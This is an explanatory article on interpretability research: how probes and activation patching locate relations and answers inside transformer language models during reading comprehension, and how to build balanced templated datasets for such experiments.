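# Locating answers and relations inside language models during reading comprehension

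## What it means to locate an answer or a relation inside a language model

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. When the model is given a short passage and a question about it, the continuation it predicts is, in easy cases, the answer. Researchers call this task reading comprehension, and Onishi (2020) says in *Relation/Entity-Centric Reading Comprehension* that it tests reading only if the question requires information from the passage. To get from the question to the answer, the network performs a long series of calculations on vectors, which are lists of numbers. The relation is what the question asks about. Locating the answer or the relation means finding the stages of the calculations at which the vectors carry it.

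A language model might be given the passage "Ann was born in Oslo. Ann works in Lima. Ben was born in Cairo. Ben works in Quito." and the question "Where was Ann born?" The prompt, which is all the text the model receives, ends with "Answer:". The fact that answers the question consists of an entity (Ann), a relation ("was born in") and an answer (Oslo). Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) call these the subject, relation and attribute in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, and other papers call the answer the "object" or "target entity".

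Asking "Where does Ann work?" instead changes both the relation and the answer, which goes from Oslo to Lima. This makes the two hard to locate separately, because a difference in a vector between the two prompts could come from either change.

### From the prompt to the next word

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In an example from Geva and colleagues, the name "Pietro Mennea" becomes four tokens. An answer like "Washington" can likewise start with the token "Wash", and many experiments score only that first token. The model looks up a starting vector for each token and then passes all the vectors through a stack of layers.

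Each layer has an attention part and an MLP part (short for multi-layer perceptron, a small feed-forward network). Attention moves information between tokens: for every token it computes weights over that token and the ones before it, and brings in a mixture of their vectors according to the weights. It consists of several heads that do this in parallel, each with its own weights. The MLP works on each token's vector separately, so attention is the only route by which information can travel from one token to another. Both parts add their output to the vector that is already there. For token $t$ and layer $\ell$,

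$$h_t^{\ell} = h_t^{\ell-1} + a_t^{\ell} + m_t^{\ell},$$

where $h$ is the token's vector, $a$ the output of attention and $m$ the output of the MLP.

The running sum $h$ is the residual stream, and "internal state" below means its value at a given layer and token. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) unroll the formula in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, to show that the state at any layer equals the starting vector plus everything that attention and MLPs have added since. So something added at layer 5 can still be present at layer 25 even if no layer in between uses it.

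The model studied in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers per token. After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual stream by one more matrix to get a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities.

The model predicts the first token of the answer only from the state at the final position, which is the last token of the prompt. In these models, each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so the final position is the only one with access to the whole prompt. The final token in the example is a colon, which is unrelated to Ann, births or Oslo, so any information about them in its state arrived through attention.

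Because attention is backward-looking and the passage comes before the question, the states at the passage tokens are the same whichever question follows. They may well record that Ann was born in Oslo and works in Lima, but only states from the question onwards can record which of these facts answers the question.

### Two coordinates and two senses of "where"

Each internal state is thus identified by a layer and a token position. The prompt about Ann has roughly 30 tokens, so a 32-layer model produces close to a thousand internal states for it. A statement like "the answer is at layer 20" is incomplete without the position. The starting vector at the token "Oslo" already contains the city, but researchers usually want to know at which layer it reaches the final position.

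"Where" can also mean either the addresses from which an observer can read the answer or the relation, or the addresses whose content the model uses for its prediction. Researchers use a different method to find each kind.

A probe is a simple classifier or regression that researchers train to predict a property, such as the relation being asked about, from a model's internal states at one address. If it predicts well on prompts that weren't in its training data, the property can be read from the states at that address.

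Activation patching copies the state at one location in a source run and inserts it at the same location in a target run. For example, the source prompt might ask where Ann was born (Oslo) and the target prompt where she works (Lima). If the output then shifts from Lima towards Oslo, the inserted state carries something that the model uses.

These two prompts alone cannot show whether the state carried the relation or the answer, because they differ in both.

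A probe can read information from a model's states that the model does not use when it answers. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment that used only trials where the model had answered incorrectly. A linear probe on the last layer still recovered the correct answer with an accuracy of 0.739, about 37 times chance, so the right value was available close to the output even though the model produced another one. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) splits a model's states into many small components called features. Removing the features that both the probe and the model's output depended on flipped the output far more often than removing an equal number that only the probe relied on. Much of what the probe picked up therefore had little influence on the model's behaviour.

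A model can also depend on a state from which a probe recovers little. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied vision transformers that count objects in images. At the middle layers, probes recovered little about the count from the object tokens, yet patching those tokens flipped the prediction. At the final layer, probes recovered the count easily from the object tokens, but patching them no longer affected the prediction. These results don't show which layers matter in a language model, but there too, a weak probe result does not rule out that the model depends on the state.

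Barez and colleagues explain that even a clean patching result is limited, because transformers often hold the same information in several places and a component with a strong effect may be only a small part of the mechanism. Finding the layer that holds the information also doesn't show how the model computed it.

### Reading an answer and recalling one

Models can answer many questions without a passage. GPT-2 and GPT-J, the models Geva and colleagues studied, complete "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple", a fact stored in their weights during training. Researchers call this parametric knowledge, as opposed to contextual knowledge, which comes from the prompt.

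Geva and colleagues traced how this recall works. In the early layers, the MLPs add information related to the subject to the state at its last token. When the researchers translated GPT-2's state for "Iron Man" at layer 40 into vocabulary words, the highest-scoring words included Marvel, Avenger, armor and Stark. Information about the relation then moves to the final position, and in later layers attention extracts the attribute that matches the relation from the subject's enriched state.

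The evidence for that order came from blocking attention between the final position and other tokens, a few layers at a time. Blocking attention to the subject tokens in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the right answer by up to 60 per cent. Blocking attention to the remaining tokens, which express the relation, cut it by 35 to 45 per cent, with the largest drop at earlier layers.

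Recall cannot produce Oslo as the birthplace of an arbitrary Ann, because the weights contain no birthplace for her. The model has to get the city from the passage, and the layers it uses may differ from those used for recall. Some evidence suggests that the mechanisms differ. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) reviews work that found separate "in-context heads" and "memory heads". When the prompt supported London and the weights supported Warsaw, the in-context heads favoured London and the memory heads favoured Warsaw. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) compared tasks that draw on stored knowledge with tasks that require understanding the context, and found that the most influential heads differed between the two kinds of task in every model but one.

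Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, tried to tell from a model's internal states whether it had recalled an answer or read it in the passage. They first checked whether the model could name an entity without the passage. If it could, they deleted the name from the passage to force recall, and if it could not, they left the name in to force reading. On three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, a probe distinguished the two cases with a macro-F1 of up to 0.96, where 1 is perfect. In a two-dimensional projection of the states, the cases overlapped in the early layers and separated from the middle layers on. Some of the probe's success may come from the wording of the passages, since a classifier that saw only the text scored between 0.65 and 0.68, though this is well below the probe's best score.

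Familiar names make reading hard to study because a model can produce the same answer from the passage or from stored knowledge. If the passage states that Marie Curie was born in Warsaw and the model answers "Warsaw", we can't tell from the output whether it used the passage. *SynthWorlds* (Gu, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) measured how much the names matter by using two versions of the same documents, one with real names and one with invented names of the same type. Geoffrey Hinton became Caleb Ardent, and Toronto became Metrovale. On questions that required combining several facts, models without the documents scored about 20 out of 100 on the real names (by word overlap with the correct answer) and near zero on the invented ones. With the relevant documents in the prompt, they did at least as well on the invented names as on the real ones, which Gu and colleagues attribute to the absence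 of stored knowledge that could interfere.

Older models handled renamed entities less well. *On the Robustness of Reading Comprehension Models to Entity Renaming* (2021) reports that renaming the entities in a passage consistently lowered accuracy across three model architectures and five datasets. Renaming can therefore make the task harder as well as a purer test of reading, so it helps to check that a model still answers correctly before looking inside it.

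Even unfamiliar names need to be drawn anew for each item in a dataset. If Ann were born in Oslo in every item, a probe could score well on the answer just by detecting Ann. Drawing new names each time means that only the passage connects Ann with Oslo.

### Anonymised news and early neural readers

The idea is older than the transformer. In *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend*, Hermann, Kočiský and colleagues (2015) built about a million questions from CNN and Daily Mail articles by deleting one entity at a time from the bullet points that summarise each article. They saw that many of these questions could be answered without reading the article. For example, simple word statistics from the Daily Mail suggest "cancer" as the missing word in "The hi-tech bra that helps you beat breast X".

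To solve this, they replaced every entity with a marker and shuffled the markers each time an item was loaded. An article about the television host Jeremy Clarkson became one about ent212, and the answer to the question of which producer would not press charges against him became ent193. Someone who had followed the affair could answer the original question from memory, but would need the article to answer the anonymised version.

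The shuffling also made the datasets useful for looking inside the networks, since a marker that stands for someone else each time cannot acquire a meaning of its own. Wang, Onishi and colleagues (2017), in *Emergent Predication Structure in Hidden State Vectors of Neural Readers*, took advantage of this. They examined the Stanford Reader, a network from Chen, Bolton and Manning (2016), in *A Thorough Examination of the CNN/Daily Mail Reading Comprehension Task*. It is a recurrent network, one that processes text word by word, and it produces a hidden vector $h_t$ for each word of the passage. It compares these with a vector for the question to obtain weights $\alpha_t$, and then chooses the marker $a$ whose own vector $e(a)$ gives the highest value of

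$$e(a)^{\top} \sum_t \alpha_t h_t.$$

Wang and colleagues proposed that each $h_t$ is the sum of two vectors from perpendicular subspaces. One part represents a property that the passage asserts at that point, and the other identifies the entity that has the property. They also proposed that the question vector has only a property part and $e(a)$ only an entity part. The weights would then be largest where the passage asserts the property in the question, and $e(a)$ would identify the entity that has it.

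If the hypothesis is correct, the product $e(a)^{\top} h_t$ should be a positive constant wherever word $t$ mentions $a$, and zero elsewhere. On CNN development data, it averaged 10.66 at mentions of $a$ and −0.57 at other words. One word to either side of a mention, the average was 2.32. The question vector was almost perpendicular to the entity vectors, with an average cosine of −0.03.

This is good evidence for an entity part. The evidence for the property part is weaker. The cosine between the question vector and the hidden vectors at entity mentions averaged only 0.22 and varied widely, and neither measurement tests whether a particular relation, such as "was born in", is readable.

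Anonymising names also did more than block recall. On Who-did-What, a news dataset that keeps real names, the Stanford Reader answered 45.8 per cent of the test questions correctly, and 64.5 per cent after Wang and colleagues anonymised the data and retrained the reader. A reader given the real names and a signal showing where each candidate answer occurred reached 64.4 per cent, so much of the gain probably came from being told which words refer to the same person.

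All of these were pre-transformer models. The Stanford Reader has one hidden vector for each word of the passage, while a transformer has one for each word at every layer, so Wang and colleagues had to ask only which part of a vector holds the entity, not which layer. Onishi later used the 2017 analysis to design a transformer that handles entity references explicitly. That work does not show whether an ordinary language model, trained only to predict text, separates properties from entities in the same way.

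## Building passages and questions that vary one thing at a time

To separate the relation from the answer, researchers change the passage along with the question. If Ann was born in Oslo in one passage and works there in another, "Where was Ann born?" and "Where does Ann work?" can both have the answer "Oslo". Natural text rarely contains such pairs, so researchers generate the passages with a program.

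### Templates and name lists

The program starts from templates, sentences with slots such as "[person] works in [city]". Each relation needs one template for the passage and another for the question ("Where does [person] work?"). The program fills the slots from lists of names and records the person, relation, city and clause order of every item, so nobody has to label the answers.

Researchers tested neural networks this way before the transformer existed. Sukhbaatar, Szlam and colleagues (2015) used the bAbI tasks in *End-To-End Memory Networks*. In these tasks, a series of statements like "Sam picks up an apple" precedes a question that usually has a one-word answer. The vocabulary was only 177 words, and some of the statements were irrelevant to the question. One version of their network added up the word vectors of each sentence and so ignored word order. On a task about relations between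 two things, it got 32.0 per cent of the questions wrong, while a version that encoded word positions got 3.8 per cent wrong. Two passages about Ann can expose the same weakness if they contain exactly the same words and differ only in which city goes with which relation, because a model that only counts words cannot tell them apart.

Short lists can produce a large dataset. With one person, four relations and four cities, there are 24 orders for the clauses, 24 ways to assign the cities to the relations and 4 questions, which makes 2,304 prompts. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) builds its stories from only 6 names, 12 objects and 4 locations. It also includes one version of the stories with pronounceable nonsense words and another with objects that don't fit the scene, to check whether models rely on what is plausible.

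Gu and colleagues object that templated sentences like "The job of David is a farmer" are too simple to show how models reason in realistic settings. A templated dataset can show which layers of a model hold the relation when the model reads templated text, but testing whether the same layers matter for a newspaper article requires other data.

### Making the answers comparable

The relations in a dataset should all take the same kind of answer. If one question asks where Ann was born and another asks whom she married, one answer is a city and the other is a person. A state that records only "the answer is a city" could then be mistaken for one that records the relation. Birthplace, workplace, place of study and home avoid this problem because they are all cities. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) does something similar with people. In its example,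 Eric's spouse is Tara, his child is Brad, his teacher is Jack and his boss is Nick. It stores such facts in a table and writes them out in several wordings.

It also helps if each answer is a single token. Otherwise two answers can begin with the same token, as "San Diego" and "San Jose" may, and an experiment that scores only the first token can't tell them apart. Tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, differ between models, so researchers have to check the list of cities for each model. The length of the other names matters too, because a longer name shifts every later token, and patching needs matching positions in the two prompts. *Cross-Prompt Reuse of Entity-Replacement Responses* (2026) replaces names only with others that have the same number of tokens under three tokenizers.

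Each passage should give a city for every relation that any question asks about. If a researcher inserts a state carrying the relation "works in" into a run on a passage that doesn't say where Ann works, the model has no answer to retrieve, and the patch may seem to have failed. In *Look Before You Leap*, Variengien and Winsor (2023) therefore require every question to be answerable from every passage in the same dataset.

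The wording of the question needs to vary too. "Where does Ann live?" shares a word stem with "lives in", so a state could record the word "live" without recording the relation. *Cross-Prompt Reuse of Entity-Replacement Responses* uses three wordings for each relation, including "What is the programming language for x?" and "Which programming language is x written in?" for the same relation. A finding that holds across such wordings is less likely to depend on one word in the question. The end of the prompt can stay the same. If every prompt ends with "Answer:", the final token is always a colon, so it does not contribute to differences between states.

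### Fixed and randomised entities

A dataset has fixed entities if every item uses the same names, and randomised entities if the program draws new names for each item. Fixed entities make states easy to compare. When every passage is about Ann and the same four cities, the prompts align token by token, and differences between states can't come from the names. However, the result may hold only for those names. Randomised entities test whether it holds more widely, but the changing names also add variation to the states, so finding a pattern takes more items.

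The names can stay the same while the facts change. Ann can appear in every item as long as the program keeps reassigning the cities, so that she was born in Oslo in one passage and in Cairo in the next. Similarly, the markers that Hermann and colleagues shuffled in their news articles recurred while their referents changed.

To find the relation, it makes sense to vary the people and cities widely, so that items about the same relation have little else in common. A classifier that identifies the answer needs many examples in which each city is correct, so it makes sense to use a short, fixed list of cities and vary the people and relations.

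Each city should be the correct answer equally often for every relation. If Oslo were the answer to half of the birth questions but only a tenth of the work questions, a classifier could guess the relation by recognising Oslo. A classifier can also memorise names and phrasings from its training data, so the test data should include some that don't appear in training. *Cross-Prompt Reuse of Entity-Replacement Responses* divides its data into blocks that share no relations, entities or question templates.

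Replacing familiar names affects the accuracy of newer models too. In *Analysis of Inverse Relation Directionality in Large Language Models*, Efeoglu and Paschke (2026) tested five models on 5,457 sentences covering 27 relations. The models chose the relation between two named entities from three options, such as "child", "father" and "followed by". Efeoglu and Paschke then repeated the test with synthetic names, so that Niels Bohr became Devin Rodriguez, and with the placeholders XXX and YYY.

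The effect differed between the two sources of sentences. For FewRel, a collection of sentences labelled with relations, the average score without definitions of the relations fell from 42.5 with the original names to 39.6 with synthetic names and 37.7 with placeholders. For TekGen, a similar collection, the score was almost unchanged with synthetic names (55.2 and 55.0). Scores for individual models sometimes changed much more. In one FewRel condition, Qwen2.5-7B's score fell from 69.6 to 14.4 with synthetic names, but only to 53.4 with placeholders. In another, Llama-3.1-8B's score rose slightly with synthetic names, from 67.3 to 68.9.

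Unfamiliarity is only one possible reason for these changes. The software that replaced the names missed some of them. In a sentence about Niels Bohr and his son Aage, it changed the father's name to Devin Rodriguez but left the son's as Aage. A new name can also suggest a different gender, which matters when the options include "father" or "mother". Efeoglu and Paschke therefore say that their experiment doesn't isolate familiarity. Some of these problems are avoidable. Gu and colleagues, for example, also change names derived from the one they replace, so when Toronto becomes Metrovale, the University of Toronto becomes the University of Metrovale.

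For questions about Ann, the cities can be real because the model has no stored facts about her. Real cities are also more likely than invented ones to be single tokens.

### Wrong answers and contextual entrainment

If the passage says only that Ann was born in Oslo, a model can answer "Where was Ann born?" by repeating the only city mentioned, so a correct answer doesn't show that it used the birthplace relation. The passage should also include cities that are wrong answers to this question but right answers to another.

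In *Sorting through the noise*, Pandia and Ettinger (2021) tested how distracting sentences affect language models' predictions. They gave eight versions of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 short texts such as "Sebastian lives in France. The capital of Sebastian's country is", and kept only items for which all the models preferred the right capital to the other capitals in the set. Adding a single related distractor, such as "Rowan lives in Indonesia", clearly lowered accuracy, while unrelated ones, such as "Rowan drives a car", lowered it only gradually as more were added.

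The order of the clauses also mattered. When the question was about the last person mentioned, so the distractor came earlier, the sharp drop after one distractor disappeared in every model except the smallest GPT-2. If the correct city is always in the last clause, a model can succeed by outputting the most recent city. The models tested are small by current standards, but this shortcut is available to any model. Shuffling the clauses so that the answer appears equally often in each position removes the shortcut.

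A word becomes more probable once it has appeared in the prompt, even if it is irrelevant to the question. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) call this contextual entrainment in *Llama See, Llama Do*. They asked GPT-2 XL and four Llama models simple questions, such as what colour mangoes are on the inside, and put a short context before each question. The context was a related fact ("On the inside, bananas are white"), an unrelated fact ("The capital of Canada is Ottawa") or a single random word ("Promotion"). They compared the logit of the word from the context, such as "Ottawa", with and without the context.

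In Llama-3.1-8B, the average logit rose from 3.05 to 7.96 for words from unrelated facts and from 3.19 to 7.19 for random words. For the unrelated facts, the word's average probability rose thirtyfold, from about 0.00008 to 0.0025. The logit of the correct answer fell by a little over 1 in both cases, to about 15.5, so it normally stayed much higher. False statements about another subject, such as "On the inside, bananas are green", had a stronger effect than true ones.

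When an experiment compares the logits of competing answers, such as cities, the passage should mention all of them equally often and in similar clauses. If it mentions Oslo but not Lima, Oslo's logit rises simply because the word is there, so part of its lead over Lima has nothing to do with the question. In a patching experiment, the target passage should meet this requirement, because the model still has access to it after the researcher inserts the source state.

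Choosing a larger model doesn't solve the problem. *Better and Worse with Scale* (Kukreja, Sah et al., 2026) measured entrainment in seven models with 111 million to 13 billion parameters. From the smallest to the largest, the boost to a random word grew from 0.82 to 1.97 logits, while the boost from a false answer to the question itself, such as "The capital of Germany is Munich", shrank from 9.69 to 2.30. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (Liu and Chu, 2026) found across 26 models that whole sentences from the prompt also become more probable, and that this effect weakens with size. Kukreja and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at suppressing statements that conflict with their stored knowledge. If so, that ability may not help with templated passages, since a statement like "Ann lives in Cairo" doesn't conflict with anything the model has stored.

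The boost may also differ between relations. Niu and colleagues traced entrainment to 3 to 10 per cent of attention heads and found a different set for each relation, with some overlap. Switching off a relation's set removed most of the effect. Liu and Chu found a smaller set shared by many relations, and *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) proposes an account that combines the two findings. Until this is settled, balancing the cities within each relation is safer than subtracting an average boost afterwards.

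### Answering with a word instead of a letter

In multiple-choice tests, the model usually has to answer with a letter from A to D. Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, showed that this adds a step to the task. In their simplest test, the model is told that corn is yellow and asked what colour corn is. Every model they tried produced the colour word every time, but some failed when they had to give the letter next to the colour. Olmo 7B learned to give the correct letter only between 80,000 and 100,000 steps into its training, when its accuracy rose from near chance to nearly 100 per cent.

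The extra step also appears when the model is patched layer by layer. In the instruction-tuned version of Olmo 7B, Wiegreffe and colleagues patched the state at the final position between prompts that differed in which option was correct. The output switched at layer 24. When they kept the correct option in the same place and changed the labels from letters to numbers, the output switched at layer 29. They suggest that layer 24 may encode the position of the correct option and layer 29 its symbol. With the unusual labels Q, Z, R and X, the model gave some probability to A, B, C and D in earlier layers, though these were not in the prompt, and switched to the right labels at layer 29.

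The questions about Ann ask for the city itself rather than a letter, because with letter answers researchers could easily mistake the layer that produces the letter for the layer that holds the city.

### Holding the answer or the relation constant

With these rules in place, researchers can build pairs of prompts that have one thing in common. A constant-answer pair consists of two prompts with the same correct answer and different relations. For example:

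- "Ann was born in Oslo and works in Lima. Where was Ann born?"
- "Ann was born in Lima and works in Oslo. Where does Ann work?"

The answer is Oslo in both cases, so the answer word can't explain a difference between the states at the final position. The relation could explain it, but so could the wording of the question or the position of the answer, because Oslo is in the first clause of one passage and the second clause of the other.

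"Ann was born in Oslo and works in Lima" and "Ann works in Oslo and was born in Lima" both put Oslo in the first clause, but they state the relations in opposite orders. The passages have to differ somehow if questions about the two relations are to have the same answer, because each relation has its own city within a passage. So a single pair can't show that a difference inside the model is due to the relation. Researchers need many pairs, with questions about each relation targeting each clause equally often, so that position doesn't predict the relation.

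A constant-relation pair consists of two prompts that ask about the same relation and have different answers:

- "Ann was born in Oslo and works in Lima. Where was Ann born?"
- "Ann was born in Lima and works in Oslo. Where was Ann born?"

The questions are identical and the answer is in the first clause both times, so a difference between the states can't reflect the relation, the wording of the question, or which clause holds the answer. But Ann's workplace has changed along with her birthplace. A state that recorded only the last city mentioned would also differ between the prompts, even though that city is the wrong answer in both.

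Replacing only the birthplace, for example with Rome, would keep the workplace the same. But the two passages would then contain different words, and entrainment would favour Oslo after one and Rome after the other. Swapping the cities controls for entrainment, and replacing one controls for the wrong answer, so both kinds of pair are useful. Moving the birth clause in only one passage would change the answer's position as well as the answer.

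Activation patching with a constant-answer pair cannot show whether a state carries the answer word. The source and target have the same correct answer, so the output stays the same whether the inserted state carries that answer or has no effect. Likewise, patching with a constant-relation pair cannot show whether a state carries the relation.

*Relation Before Entity* (Agarwal, 2026) addressed a related ambiguity in an experiment on recalled facts, without a passage. The target prompt asked for the capital of France, and the source prompt asked for its language. If inserting a state from the source prompt changes the output from "Paris" to "French", that state may have carried either the relation "language of" or the word "French". Agarwal therefore also took states from a prompt about the language of Japan. With these states, the model outputs "French" if it applies the source relation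 to France, and "Japanese" if it copies the source answer. At the layer where the relation transferred most strongly, 79 to 86 per cent of outputs, depending on the model, showed the source relation applied to the target entity, and at most 11 per cent were copies of the source answer.

### A pair with four distinct outcomes

Reading comprehension adds one more possibility, since a state may carry the position of the answer in the passage. To tell all the possibilities apart, the source prompt has to differ from the target prompt in its relation, its answer word and the position of its answer, and each of these has to lead to a different city. Four cities are enough:

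- Target prompt: "Ann was born in Oslo, works in Lima, studied in Rome and lives in Cairo. Where does Ann live?"
- Source prompt: "Ann was born in Lima, studied in Rome, works in Oslo and lives in Cairo. Where does Ann work?"

Without patching, the model should answer "Cairo" to the target prompt and "Oslo" to the source prompt. At some layer, a researcher patches the source run's final-position state into the target run. The remaining layers process the inserted state, but they can still attend to the target passage.

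| Output | What the inserted state carried | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Lima | The relation "works in" | Ann works in Lima in the target passage |
| Rome | The position of the answer, the third clause | The third clause of the target passage contains Rome |
| Oslo | The answer word | Oslo is the correct answer to the source prompt |
| Cairo | Nothing that affected the output | Cairo is the target prompt's own answer |

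"Lima" is the most informative result because it is neither the source answer nor the target answer. The model can produce it systematically only by combining the relation from one prompt with the passage from the other.

A program can check whether a pair has this property. Let $r$ be the relation in the source question, $p$ the position of the source answer and $w$ the answer word. Write $T(r)$ for the city that the target passage gives for relation $r$, $T[p]$ for the city in its clause $p$, and $a$ for the target's own answer. The pair is usable if

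$$T(r),\quad T[p],\quad w,\quad a$$

are four different cities. In the example, they are Lima, Rome, Oslo and Cairo.

Random pairing rarely produces this. The source prompt must ask about a different relation from the target, which leaves three choices. Each choice leaves two possible positions for the source answer, and each position leaves one possible word. So 6 of the 64 (4 × 4 × 4) combinations of relation, position and word are usable. The other clauses can appear in any order, with the remaining cities in any arrangement, so 216 of the 2,304 possible source prompts qualify, or 9.4 per cent. The program therefore has to construct the pairs deliberately or discard about nine out of ten random pairs.

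Even a usable pair leaves some ambiguity. The third of four clauses is also the second from the end, so the answer "Rome" doesn't show whether the model tracks position from the start or the end. Source passages with an extra clause would separate the two. The answer "Oslo" could mean that the state contained the word itself or a pointer to where it occurs in the passage. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) builds this distinction into its experiments. Since Ann is the only person in both passages, the pair can't show how the model keeps track of who did what.

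A single output is also weak evidence. A patch that just disrupts the model could produce any of the cities, and some models may answer Rome more often whatever the question is. Rotating the cities through the four roles cancels this bias, because each city then indicates the relation equally often. Disruption is a plausible explanation if the three changed outcomes are equally common after rotation, but not if one of them dominates at a particular layer. A state may also carry two kinds of information, such as the relation and the position. The output then shows only which had the stronger effect, so it helps to record the logits of all four cities as well as the top answer.

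### Why two cities are too few

With only two cities, there are two possible outputs, so some of the four explanations must predict the same one. Suppose the target passage is "Ann was born in Oslo and works in Lima", the target question is where she was born, and the source question is where she works. There are four ways to write the source passage with the same two cities, and the table gives the output that each explanation predicts for each of them.

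| Source passage | Relation | Position | Answer word | No effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Born in Oslo, works in Lima | Lima | Lima | Lima | Oslo |
| Born in Lima, works in Oslo | Lima | Lima | Oslo | Oslo |
| Works in Lima, born in Oslo | Lima | Oslo | Lima | Oslo |
| Works in Oslo, born in Lima | Lima | Oslo | Oslo | Oslo |

The simplest design uses the same passage twice and changes only the question, as in the top row. If the output becomes "Lima", the state may have carried the relation, the position or the answer word. A researcher who considered only the answer word would conclude that the layer holds the answer, when it might hold only the relation.

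Swapping the cities turns this into a constant-answer pair, in which an output of "Lima" rules out the answer word as what the state carried, but not the relation or the position. Swapping the clauses as well gives the bottom row, where the model would output "Lima" only if the state carried the relation. This row is a good test for the relation, but it doesn't help locate the answer, because the model would output "Oslo" whether the state carried the answer word, the position or nothing.

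With all four kinds of pair, we can estimate the shares by subtraction. If the output is "Lima" in 60 per cent of the pairs from the bottom row and 80 per cent of those from the second row, position would account for the additional 20 percentage points. But this assumes that the state carries each kind of information equally often in all four kinds of pair. Using four cities avoids this assumption, because the explanations then predict different outputs within the same pair.

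### Keeping the items that the model answers correctly

The predictions in both tables assume that the model can do the task. If it answers "Rome" to the unpatched target prompt, then "Rome" after the patch is not evidence about position. Wiegreffe and colleagues therefore patch only when the model answers both prompts correctly. If a model is right 80 per cent of the time and its errors on the two prompts are independent, this filter would remove about 36 per cent of the pairs.

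The filter can also undo the balance of the dataset. If the model does better when the answer is in the last clause, too many of the surviving items will have their answers there, and position will again predict something it shouldn't. Similarly, if the model answers questions about birthplaces more accurately than questions about workplaces, too many birthplace questions will survive. Relations, cities and positions therefore need to be counted again after filtering, and more items dropped until they are balanced. The accuracy before filtering also needs to be reported, because the results apply only to the kind of item the model gets right.

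A second check is to ask the questions without the passage. With an invented person, Ann, and four equally frequent cities, the model should choose the correct city about a quarter of the time. A higher score would mean that the question contains a clue to the answer, such as a name that suggests a country. The solution is to change the names or reassign the cities and run the check again. Removing only the items the model guesses correctly would be a mistake, because a quarter of guesses are correct by chance.

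## Probing each layer for the answer and the relation

With a balanced dataset, researchers can train two sets of probes on the model's states at each layer, one to predict the relation in the question and the other to predict the correct city. If the probes can first predict the relation at layer 12 and the city at layer 20, this suggests that the model identifies the relation before it retrieves the answer.

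### Choosing a position and training the probes

The first decision is which token's states to probe. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) found that probes can easily read the identity of the input word in the earliest layers, so a probe that names the city at the token "Oslo" doesn't show that the model has identified it as the answer. The final position is a better choice because the token there, a colon, doesn't reveal the answer. *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026) also warns that a property can look absent only because researchers probed the wrong layer or token.

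The prompt should end just before the answer. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) probed models while they wrote out their reasoning. At layer 20 of Qwen3.5-4B, a probe's accuracy was 0.906 for the candidate answer the model was about to mention, but only 0.212 for the final answer. If the prompt ends with "Answer:", the next word is the final answer, so the probe can't confuse it with a candidate mentioned during reasoning. However, a probe for the answer is then also a probe for the next word.

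The researchers then run the model on every prompt and save the state at the final position after each layer, along with the starting vector, which counts as layer 0. With 2,304 prompts and a 32-layer model that has 4,096 numbers per state, they save about 311 million numbers. The model doesn't change.

For each layer $\ell$, the relation probe has a weight vector $w_r$ and a constant $b_r$ for every relation $r$. It turns a state $h^\ell$ into probabilities:

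$$P(r \mid h^{\ell}) = \frac{\exp(w_r \cdot h^{\ell} + b_r)}{\sum_{r'} \exp(w_{r'} \cdot h^{\ell} + b_{r'})}.$$

Suppose the scores $w_r \cdot h^\ell + b_r$ for one prompt are 2 for "was born in", 1 for "works in" and 0 for the other two. The probe then gives "was born in" a probability of 61 per cent, "works in" 22 per cent and the others 8 per cent each. Training adjusts the weights and constants to make the correct relation as probable as possible across the training prompts. The answer probe has the same form, with cities in place of relations.

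The probe is linear because a more powerful classifier might do part of the computation itself. If a state contained the question and all four facts about Ann, such a classifier could look up the right city, and researchers would wrongly conclude that the model had already done so.

With 4,096 numbers per state and only 2,304 prompts, even a linear probe can almost always fit the training labels perfectly, including random ones, so only its accuracy on new prompts matters. For the relation probe, the test prompts should use people, cities and question wordings that were not in the training data. The answer probe needs the same cities in both sets because they are its labels, but the people and wordings can be new. Splitting the prompts at random isn't enough, because the same names would appear in both sets. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026), which probed models on short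 stories, left entire types of scenario out of the training data for this reason.

### An invented example

The last step is to plot accuracy against layer. The numbers below are invented for a setup with a 32-layer model, four relations, four cities that appear in every passage, and 400 test prompts.

| Layer | Relation probe (%) | Answer probe (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 25 |
| 8 | 41 | 26 |
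| 12 | 83 | 27 |
| 16 | 94 | 34 |
| 20 | 95 | 71 |
| 24 | 93 | 96 |
| 32 | 88 | 97 |

Chance accuracy is 25 per cent for both probes. With 400 prompts, the standard error at chance is about 2.2 percentage points, so the answer probe's 27 per cent at layer 12 could be luck. Testing 33 layers is likely to produce a few lucky results, and after correcting for the number of tests, a layer would need about 32 per cent to stand out. The answer probe exceeds that threshold at layer 16, with 34 per cent, although most of the rise comes in later layers.

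Chance accuracy is less obvious when the cities vary from passage to passage. Suppose the program draws each passage's four cities from a list of 20. A blind guess would be right 5 per cent of the time, but a probe that detects which cities the passage mentions and picks one of them at random would be right 25 per cent of the time. An accuracy of 25 per cent would show only that the state encodes which cities the passage mentions.

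### What else could explain a high accuracy

A common control is to shuffle the training labels, so that each state is paired with a random relation, and train the same probe again. Its accuracy should fall to chance. If it stays higher, the true baseline is higher than assumed, perhaps because one relation is more frequent or because the researchers reported the best of many layers. In *Knowing Before Answering* (2026), probes sorted the evidence retrieved for a question into three classes. Across 13 models, they scored between 0.69 and 0.91 with the real labels and 0.332 on average with shuffled ones, almost exactly the one third expected by chance.

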